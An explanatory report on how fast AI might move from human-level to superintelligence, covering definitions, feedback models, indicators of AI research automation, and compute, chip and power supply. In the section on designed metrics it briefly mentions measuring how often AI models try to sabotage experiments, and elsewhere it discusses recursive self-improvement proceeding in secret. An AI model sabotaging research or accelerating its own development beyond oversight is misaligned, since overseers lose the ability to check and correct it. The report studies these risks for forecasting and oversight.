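# Tracking the speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence

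## What is being timed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is more capable than large organisations of humans across a broad range of tasks. The idea that ASI might follow quickly on AGI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still disagree about whether the step would take months or decades. The answer matters because governments, companies and everyone else would have that long to adjust to AGI before ASI arrived.

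Much of the disagreement concerns two opposing processes. AI can do a growing share of the research that produces better AI, which speeds up progress. But a maturing field usually needs ever more people and money to keep advancing at the same rate. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), points out that a small difference between the rates at which these two effects grow decides the long-run outcome, and that this difference is hard to measure early on.

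### The two thresholds

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Today's systems lack the generality to meet this definition, but they already beat people at many things, so the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

The bar for ASI is much higher. It excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. ASI would reliably outperform such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to do better within a year than they did in 200,000 person-years. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could in principle build ASI and hand it the problem, and then no machine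 would ever count as better than they are.

This definition is imprecise. The paper's summary refers to thousands of experts working for years, which lowers the bar by up to a factor of ten. The paper also considers but does not adopt a stricter test, under which ASI would arrive when a large group of humans could no longer improve on what the system does alone. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

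The authors accept rough thresholds because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Their theoretical reference point is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can calculate that score, so it supports the idea of a distance between AGI and ASI but can't be used to measure it. Real systems are also uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Two forecasters could accept the same definition of AGI and still disagree about whether the transition has started.

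Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI:

- Scaling means more computing power, larger models and more data, along much the same lines as in the past decade.
- A new paradigm would change the underlying method, for instance by replacing today's model architectures or the way developers train them.
- Collectives of agents could become far more capable than any member, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could.
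- Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Progress on one route can help the others, and all four may run at once. Only scaling has a historical record that forecasters can fit a curve to.

### Date, interval and rate

A forecast about advanced AI may concern the date of AGI, the interval from AGI to ASI, or the current rate of progress. People often argue about one of these using evidence about another.

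Most public forecasts are about when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that it could arrive in four years or even sooner (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). His forecast gives a possible start date for the transition to superintelligence, but not whether the transition would take six months or thirty years.

Of the three, only the current rate can be measured now, because it compares AI models that already exist. The date of AGI is in the future, at least for anyone who thinks present systems fall short of it. The interval ends with superintelligence, which everyone agrees has not arrived, and there is no earlier transition of this kind to calibrate against. Any figure for the interval therefore comes from a forecasting model, whether written down or intuitive. The inputs to that model include the measured rate, the distance still to cover, and how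 the rate will change along the way.

### How the thresholds set the interval

A simple model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) illustrates how much the timing depends on the distance between AGI and ASI. It puts AI capability on a scale from 0, where it stands today, to 1, the most that the present research paradigm can deliver. The scale is logarithmic and measures how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen. The paper sets AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8.

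Suppose first that AI gives no help to AI research. Progress then slows as the remaining headroom shrinks, and Burtsev assumes that its speed is proportional to the square of that headroom. At 0.5 the field moves at a quarter of its starting speed, and at 0.8 at one twenty-fifth. The time needed to reach capability $x$ is

$$T(x) = \frac{x}{r(1-x)},$$

where $r$ is the starting speed. For AGI this comes to $1/r$, and for ASI to $4/r$. The second crossing takes four times as long as the first, whatever $r$ may be. Burtsev picks $r$ so that AGI arrives in 2050, 24 years from now, which is the median date in one survey of experts. ASI then arrives after 96 years, and the interval is 72.

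The 72-year interval depends on two thresholds that Burtsev stipulated and calls illustrative, so it is not a forecast. With the same formula, lowering the ASI threshold to 0.7 shortens the interval to 32 years and raising it to 0.9 lengthens it to 192, even though the technology advances identically in all three cases. The interval also depends on the starting speed. If AGI takes four years, as Hassabis thinks possible, the original thresholds give an interval of 12 years.

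Burtsev then lets AI capability raise the productivity of AI research, with a delay of half a year, and makes this feedback progressively stronger.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

From the top row to the bottom one, AGI comes about five times sooner, while the interval shrinks by a factor of 160. Feedback compounds as capability grows, so it moves the later threshold far more than the earlier one. Two people with fairly similar dates for AGI can therefore reasonably hold very different views of what comes after it. No direct estimates of feedback strength exist, so Burtsev chose values that span different kinds of behaviour, and it remains unknown which row resembles the real world.

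The model also shows why a high current rate doesn't establish that progress is self-amplifying. More money, computing power or researchers would raise $r$ and make progress fast even without a self-amplifying loop. And a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may add so little at first that nobody can distinguish it from ordinary acceleration.

### Shapes of growth

Intervals also depend on the shape of the curve AI follows from one threshold to the other. The table shows four quantities that all start at 100 and reach 125 after a year.

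| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 | 350 |
| Exponential | 100 | 125 | 156 | 195 | 244 | 305 | 931 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 125 | 167 | 250 | 500 | infinite | – |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 300 | 100 | 125 | 152 | 178 | 203 | 225 | 284 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 25. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, here 1.25. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity. The yearly gain goes from 25% to 33%, then 50%, then 100%, and the formula reaches infinity in year five. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where the popular word comes from. An S-curve speeds up while it is far below its ceiling and flattens as it gets close. After two years, the four rows are within 17 points of one another, a gap that could be lost in noisy data.

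People take hyperbolic growth in AI seriously because of recursive self-improvement. If better AI makes AI research faster, the growth rate depends on the level already reached. Genewein and colleagues still consider sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because in finite natural systems something usually slows growth long before the singularity, producing an S-curve. They add that nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research. If it bends only after ASI, the time from human-level AI to ASI would be the same as if it never bent.

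Choosing the quantity for the vertical axis is harder. A common choice is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises as improved methods need less computing to reach a given level of performance. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the computing its methods need has four times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows exponentially, by a factor of roughly ten each year.

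Capability does not have to follow the same curve as effective compute. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. The shape of a curve can also depend on the scale used to plot it. For example, a straight line on Burtsev's logarithmic scale means that costs are falling exponentially.

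Growth in effective compute could matter even if individual models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI so expensive that its owners can run only 1,000 copies. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, they could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such a population would amount to ASI, which depends on how well the copies work together and which problems they face. If it would, the interval could end without any single model becoming smarter than the first AGI.

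Anything that raises the rate of AI progress is a driver. A friction lowers the rate without necessarily stopping progress. Growth in computing power is a driver, and so is AI's own contribution to research. Genewein and colleagues name seven frictions:

- the data wall
- the economics of AI progress
- the pretraining paradigm running out of steam
- research getting harder
- the abstraction barrier
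- the evaluation problem
- deliberate slowdown, regulation and governance, and societal backlash

They regard how much each friction matters as an open research question. The answer can also depend on the route. For example, the cost of chips and energy greatly constrains progress that relies on scaling alone, but constrains progress from better algorithms much less.

### Older definitions of takeoff

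Earlier writers mostly discussed this subject as "takeoff speed", and they did not all time the same thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, timed the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. This resembles the DeepMind definition but does not refer to a large group of experts.

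In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson timed an earlier period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could adapt to it within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of every human who does those tasks. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A threshold of 5% might reflect a few isolated successes such as automated driving, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

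Davidson's simulations gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Both medians come from the same model, so the 1.4-year difference is due entirely to which tasks are counted.

Davidson's 2.9 years end at about the point where DeepMind's interval begins, so they are not an estimate of the time from AGI to ASI. Open Philanthropy's report separately guesses that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Davidson reasons that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software research more than tenfold, at a time when algorithmic efficiency already doubles about once a year. This guess is not directly comparable with DeepMind's interval, because the two define the start and end points differently. Davidson's AGI performs practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional,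 which is a later starting point than matching the median human. His superintelligence surpasses humans very significantly at those tasks, which probably comes sooner than outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Both differences shorten Davidson's interval, so his "less than a year" and a DeepMind-style interval of several years could describe the same course of events.

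## Choosing indicators that tell a fast transition from a slow one

Any estimate of the interval from AGI to ASI depends on how the rate of progress will change along the way. Most people's expectations fit one of four hypotheses:

- Progress levels off. Each year brings less improvement than the year before.
- Progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Effective compute grows by about the same factor every year.
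- Progress speeds up once and then settles. AI assistance or a burst of spending raises the rate for a while, and then the rate stops rising.
- Progress enters self-sustaining acceleration. The rate keeps rising through recursive self-improvement, and would do so even if physical inputs such as chips stopped growing.

The length of the transition depends heavily on which hypothesis is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that ASI takes a million times the effective compute of AGI, and that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. At a steady rate, the transition takes six years. If the rate has doubled to a hundredfold a year and stays there, it takes three. If the rate has doubled and keeps doubling every year, it takes two. If the rate instead halves every year, effective compute never grows more than a hundredfold in total, and ASI does not arrive.

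*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about which of several paths AI progress is likely to take. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over more and more of AI research and the gains compound. In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the returns are too small to drive further gains, and capability levels off early. A third model applies Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about bottlenecks. If AI made 80% of research work instantaneous and left the rest as slow as before, research would go five times faster, but no faster than that until AI learned to do the rest. In the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do, and progress may be very rapid even though humans remain central to it. So evidence that AI does a growing share of research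 is not enough to tell how fast the transition will be.

### Inputs, process, outputs and effects

Inputs are the chips, money and staff that go into AI development. They give the earliest warning, since laboratories plan large training runs and reserve hardware months ahead (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Outsiders can estimate some inputs from company spending and LinkedIn staff profiles, although many leading companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. Inputs indicate the speed of the transition only indirectly, because nobody knows in advance how much capability another billion dollars of chips will add.

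Process indicators describe who or what does the research. Examples are the automation share (the fraction of AI research work that AI does at a stated level of independence) and the time researchers spend checking AI's work. These indicators measure the mechanism behind self-sustaining acceleration more directly than other indicators do. They record automation that has already happened, but they can still change before the resulting models appear. Companies hold almost all the data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined research at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

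Outputs are the models' capabilities, the closest measurable proxy for progress towards ASI. Anyone can test a released model, but a change of pace only becomes visible after several releases, when it is already well under way. Tests of AI research skills are an exception because models acquire a skill before laboratories use it, so these tests can give early notice of automation.

Effects, such as scientific discoveries and revenue, are the easiest indicators for the public to see. But they usually come last, and they depend on factors besides capability, such as how quickly customers adopt AI and how long physical experiments take. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. A year with little visible change in the wider economy is therefore weak evidence against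 a fast transition.

### Tests of a good indicator

A good indicator takes different values under different hypotheses. The share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator because it could easily keep rising under all four hypotheses. It had reached 50% of new code at Google by early 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

An indicator should also keep changing as models improve. Many benchmarks saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right and further progress no longer shows. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes them harder to use as a warning.

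An indicator should be hard to game. Companies that fear government intervention could understate how much of their research AI does, while companies looking for investors could publish only flattering results. Loose definitions make both easier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both sides may have acted in good faith, but the threshold left room for judgement, and Anthropic had a stake in how its own models were judged.

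Forecasters also need a measurement whose method stays the same from year to year, or they may mistake a change of method for a change of pace. Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Because indexes differ in the benchmarks they include, a speed-up on one may not appear on another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes one such index, and Anthropic has its own version. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's.

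Finally, the measurement should cover unreleased models. AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so an indicator limited to released models lags behind actual progress, and the lag grows if companies hold their best models back for longer. Outside evaluators can sometimes test unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

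### Compute and the acceleration factor

Genewein and colleagues find that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. One would expect that growth to continue whether progress is steady, has sped up once, or has become self-sustaining. If it does continue, that is slight evidence against progress levelling off, because investors would eventually stop paying for chips that brought no improvement, but that could take several years. Growth in compute therefore does little to distinguish these hypotheses.

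The acceleration factor, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period, is more informative. Suppose it rises from 1 to 2 while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and that capability progress is proportional to the number of doublings in effective compute. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year. If better algorithms used to supply another two, the total has risen from four to eight. Compute still supplies two, so algorithms must now supply six, three times as many as before. Something about the research has changed, which would not be expected under either levelling off or steady growth.

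This inference depends on the condition about compute. If compute growth had jumped to six doublings a year, the acceleration factor would also have been 2 without any change in research. This is why METR's researchers checked training compute when they found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers are confident faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration.

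A single high reading fits both a one-time speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, finds that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and raises the possibility that this was the start of a faster trend. It could also have been a temporary boost from, for example, an unusually large training run, which would lift capability once and leave the later pace unchanged. Only further readings can distinguish the two. Successive speed-up factors of 2, 2, 2 would suggest that the pace has settled, while 2, 3, 5 would suggest that it is still rising.

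The acceleration factor can stay at 2 even while AI's contribution grows every month. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the factor at 2 without faster compute growth, labour uplift has to keep growing. Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. If AI's contribution stopped growing, the factor would drift back down. A rising factor would not quite prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because self-sustaining acceleration would by definition continue even if the supply of chips stopped growing, and nobody can observe that directly while compute keeps growing.

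### A designed set of metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four of them, such as how often AI models try to sabotage experiments, concern only human oversight. The other ten relate to the extent of automation or the speed of progress. The table gives the researchers' ratings of how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

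| Metric | Reading that suggests more automation or faster progress | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Higher scores | High | Low |
| AI compared with humans and with mixed teams | AI does best alone | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Computing needed for a fixed level of performance | Larger yearly reductions | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Larger reported gains | High | Low |
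| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Greater involvement | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and reviewing AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, wider spread | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing among activities | More for the company's own use of AI | Moderate to high | High |
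| Computing as a share of research spending | Larger share | High | Moderate |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | More significant actions | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Staff surveys are cheap and companies don't much mind publishing them, but they are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. How a company divides its computing power is a more objective indicator, but publishing it would reveal a good deal about the company's strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

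The metrics are meant to be used together, because most of them can change for reasons other than automation. Suppose a laboratory spends $800 million on computing for research and $200 million on staff and everything else, so that computing makes up 80% of the total. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share goes up to 86% without any new automation. Data on how the laboratory divides its computing between uses can help to interpret such a change. A shift towards AI agents working inside the company points to automation, especially if customers' use is not growing as fast. Rising headcount, meanwhile, does not rule out automation. AI may make the remaining human work more valuable, so a laboratory could keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

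A more serious weakness of the set is that its metrics could miss a large acceleration. AI might do nearly all research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing the overall direction, still limited progress. The metrics would then show a great deal of automation and little acceleration. If AI took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

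According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has since reported some figures of this kind, including measures of staff productivity and AI's role in development. The paper argues, however, that no value of these metrics marks the point at which automation becomes excessive. Forecasters have a similar problem, because Chan and colleagues say which way each metric would move but not how far it would move under each hypothesis.

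### Newman's list of January 2025

In January 2025, Steve Newman, who later co-wrote the workshop report, published a list of indicators to help the general public tell whether the world was on a slow or a fast path. On the slow path, AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035, while the fast path leads to AGI within about four years. Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

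Several of Newman's indicators have been met. Newman looked for another major advance in reasoning, perhaps with superhuman results in very hard mathematics. AI has since proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and Genewein and colleagues list this among several similar mathematical results. Newman also looked for people giving AI much longer tasks, and AI has now translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Spending on computing hardware has kept growing geometrically. Agents have spread well beyond early adopters in programming, though programming is only one of the many kinds of work Newman had in mind.

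Other items remain open. Newman expected the methods behind reasoning models to carry over to tasks without clear right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures after the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify. Newman also hoped for models that keep learning from experience, but in January 2026 Toner and colleagues still listed this as a well-known area of weakness for AI. Newman set no thresholds for the items on robustness and yearly breakthroughs, so nobody can score them objectively.

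The mathematical results are less useful for distinguishing the two scenarios than they appear, because Newman's slow scenario also included increasingly impressive performance on neatly defined problems. The scenarios differ more on messy tasks, for which there is less evidence. However, the slow scenario had AI making researchers only about twice as productive, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate for Anthropic is already about ten times. The list also covers only when AGI arrives, not the transition that follows.

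### What each hypothesis predicts

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic limitation, while people who expect fast progress see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. People who expect slow progress can also explain away evidence against their view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but bottlenecks may not have taken effect yet.

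Forecasters can make such reinterpretation harder by writing down their predictions beforehand. The table below lists predictions that assume steady growth in compute, except where the row concerns compute itself. The row on labour uplift needs caution because uplift can grow even while progress stays steady, as research gets harder. So does the row on time horizon (the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), which might grow faster without any feedback loop. Todd reports a common argument that a model with the planning skills for tasks lasting weeks should soon manage tasks lasting months.

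| Indicator | Levels off | Steady exponential | Speeds up once, then settles | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (input) | Up for a while, then flat | Up | Up | Up, but not essential |
| Automation share (process) | Up, then flat; or up with little benefit | Up slowly | Up, then flat short of full automation | Up towards full automation |
| Labour uplift (process) | Flat, or up too slowly to offset harder research | Up slowly | Up quickly, then more slowly | Up faster and faster |
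| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (output) | Down | Flat | Up, then flat or down | Up repeatedly |
| Acceleration factor (output) | Down, below 1 | Flat, near 1 | Up, then flat or back towards 1 | Up repeatedly |
| Doubling time of the time horizon (output) | Up | Flat | Down, then flat | Down repeatedly |
| Capability lead of internal over released models (output) | Down | Flat | Up, then flat | Up |
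| Yearly discoveries by AI (effect) | Flat or down, after a delay | Up | Up faster for a time, after a delay | Up faster and faster, perhaps after a long delay |
| AI revenue (effect) | Up while adoption spreads, then flat | Up | Up faster for a time, after a delay | Up faster and faster, perhaps after a long delay |

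## Measuring computing power and the supplies that limit it

Forecasts of the interval from AGI to ASI often assume that effective compute will keep growing about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues get that figure by multiplying three growth rates. Each year, the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold:

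$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25.$$

They round the result down to 10 and warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower. If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving, the unrounded result would fall to 4.5. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would double the unrounded result to 22.5. The table applies these rates to the illustrative transition used earlier, in which ASI requires a million times the effective compute of AGI.

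| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three factors | 11.25x | 5.7 |
| The same, rounded down | 10x | 6.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold | 22.5x | 4.4 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5x | 9.2 |
| Spending stays flat, efficiency grows sixfold | 9x | 6.3 |

Algorithmic efficiency, the factor researchers know least about, accounts for 45% of the growth in DeepMind's calculation, measured on a logarithmic scale. Spending accounts for 38% and better chips for 17%.

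### How researchers estimate each factor

Hardware per dollar is the easiest to measure. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This ratio rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader Nvidia. Someone who saw only the later period could have mistaken the effect of a product launch for a lasting acceleration. The estimate also relies on peak figures from specification sheets, which can differ considerably from chips' performance on real work.

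Estimates of spending draw on company filings and chip sales, and they depend on whose spending one counts. DeepMind's factor of 2.5 is the yearly growth in hardware spending over the past decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) gives the same number, but for the yearly growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold, which includes improvement in the chips. Dividing by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Using 1.7 instead of 2.5 would lower DeepMind's result to about 7.7. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and using that figure would raise the result to about 16. The tenfold estimate lies between these two results, the first based on the whole industry's recent growth and the second on its largest projects.

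Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain factor because nobody can observe it directly. One way to estimate it is to measure how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen across models. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the efficiency gains in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

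The estimates vary this widely for several reasons. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support long trend lines, so an estimate may depend on a handful of models. Some statistical models assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could have made one published growth rate up to nine times too high. The estimates also miss most improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or act as an agent. And a company that tunes its models to do well on benchmarks will appear to have made more progress than it has.

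The sixfold estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds a capability index by scoring each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the price customers pay to run a model at a given level of performance, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It then restricts the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of price competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. This gives an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

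*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates that all imply that the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns running models rather than training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a far higher rate of progress by tracking the models that match an existing capability level with the least training compute. This method measures how fast the compute needed to catch up with the frontier falls, which may be faster than methods at the frontier improve.

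The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In DeepMind's calculation, that interval alone would put the growth of effective compute anywhere from 7.5-fold to almost 190-fold a year.

It is also unclear how much of the measured improvement comes from better algorithms. Much of it probably comes from better training data, and some may come from scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design when training used $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A single invention can therefore produce growing efficiency gains for years because laboratories keep training larger models. If so, the factors in DeepMind's sum are not independent. A halt in spending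 growth would also slow the measured growth in efficiency, and the 4.5-fold estimate for flat spending would be too high. The same review points to a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data might explain but scale would not.

### The latest figures for chips and training runs

Epoch AI's 2026 figures show computing growing at quite different rates depending on what one counts.

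| Quantity | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | Since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x | Since mid-2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5x | Since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49x | Since 2023 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Data on closed models since early 2025 are sparse, so this trend is partly an extrapolation. The largest training run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

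Part of that trend comes from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and at the current rate developers will reach that limit around 2027. Fivefold annual growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers could get enough chips to compensate by using more at once.

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates working capacity at around 16 million if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of the underlying sales estimates have an uncertainty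 range of about a factor of two.

Growth in the supply of new chips fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Some suppliers are growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Overall, though, the figures fit steady exponential growth, so if AI progress has sped up since 2024, faster growth in the world's chip supply is probably not the reason.

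A single laboratory's computing power can still grow faster than the industry's if the laboratory takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total.

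### Electricity and grid connections

The supply of AI computing grows only as fast as its scarcest input allows, and which input is scarcest changes over time. Electricity may be the scarcest at times. AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The computing that chips do per watt grows about 40% a year, and computing per dollar grows at about the same rate. Each dollar spent on chips therefore adds about as much electricity demand as before, so demand grows roughly in line with spending.

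A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. That gives forecasters warning, because satellite images and permits reveal construction long before the chips start running. But a developer with only an empty field may have to wait longer for a grid connection, permits and electrical equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), sites that already have these are themselves a scarce resource.

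If electricity has begun to limit computing power, the gap between chips delivered and chips running will widen as unused chips sit in warehouses. Companies will also pay heavily for data centres that already work. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre in Memphis and part of another, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal suggests that working capacity was scarce, though it doesn't show whether electricity or chips were the cause.

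More efficient chips offset part of the power shortage. Developers can also build power plants beside their data centres or seek capacity at several sites at once. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack has arranged 1.43 gigawatts for Anthropic across five sites, so a delay in one grid connection would not hold up the whole project. Developers can also split a training run across sites, but the sites must then exchange large amounts of data during the run.

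### Advanced chips and packaging

A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four leading US chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, were taking nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. The shortage eased after about a year, as TSMC expanded through 2025 and the four companies' share fell to 80–85% by the end of the year.

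The processors themselves were easier to obtain because chips for phones and computers are made on the same production lines. AI chips accounted for only about 11% of the world's most advanced production in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could get more capacity by outbidding other customers. The capacity they can take from others is limited, however, and if AI's share doubled every year, it would reach 88% in three years. Epoch AI expects advanced production to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new chips move to newer production lines.

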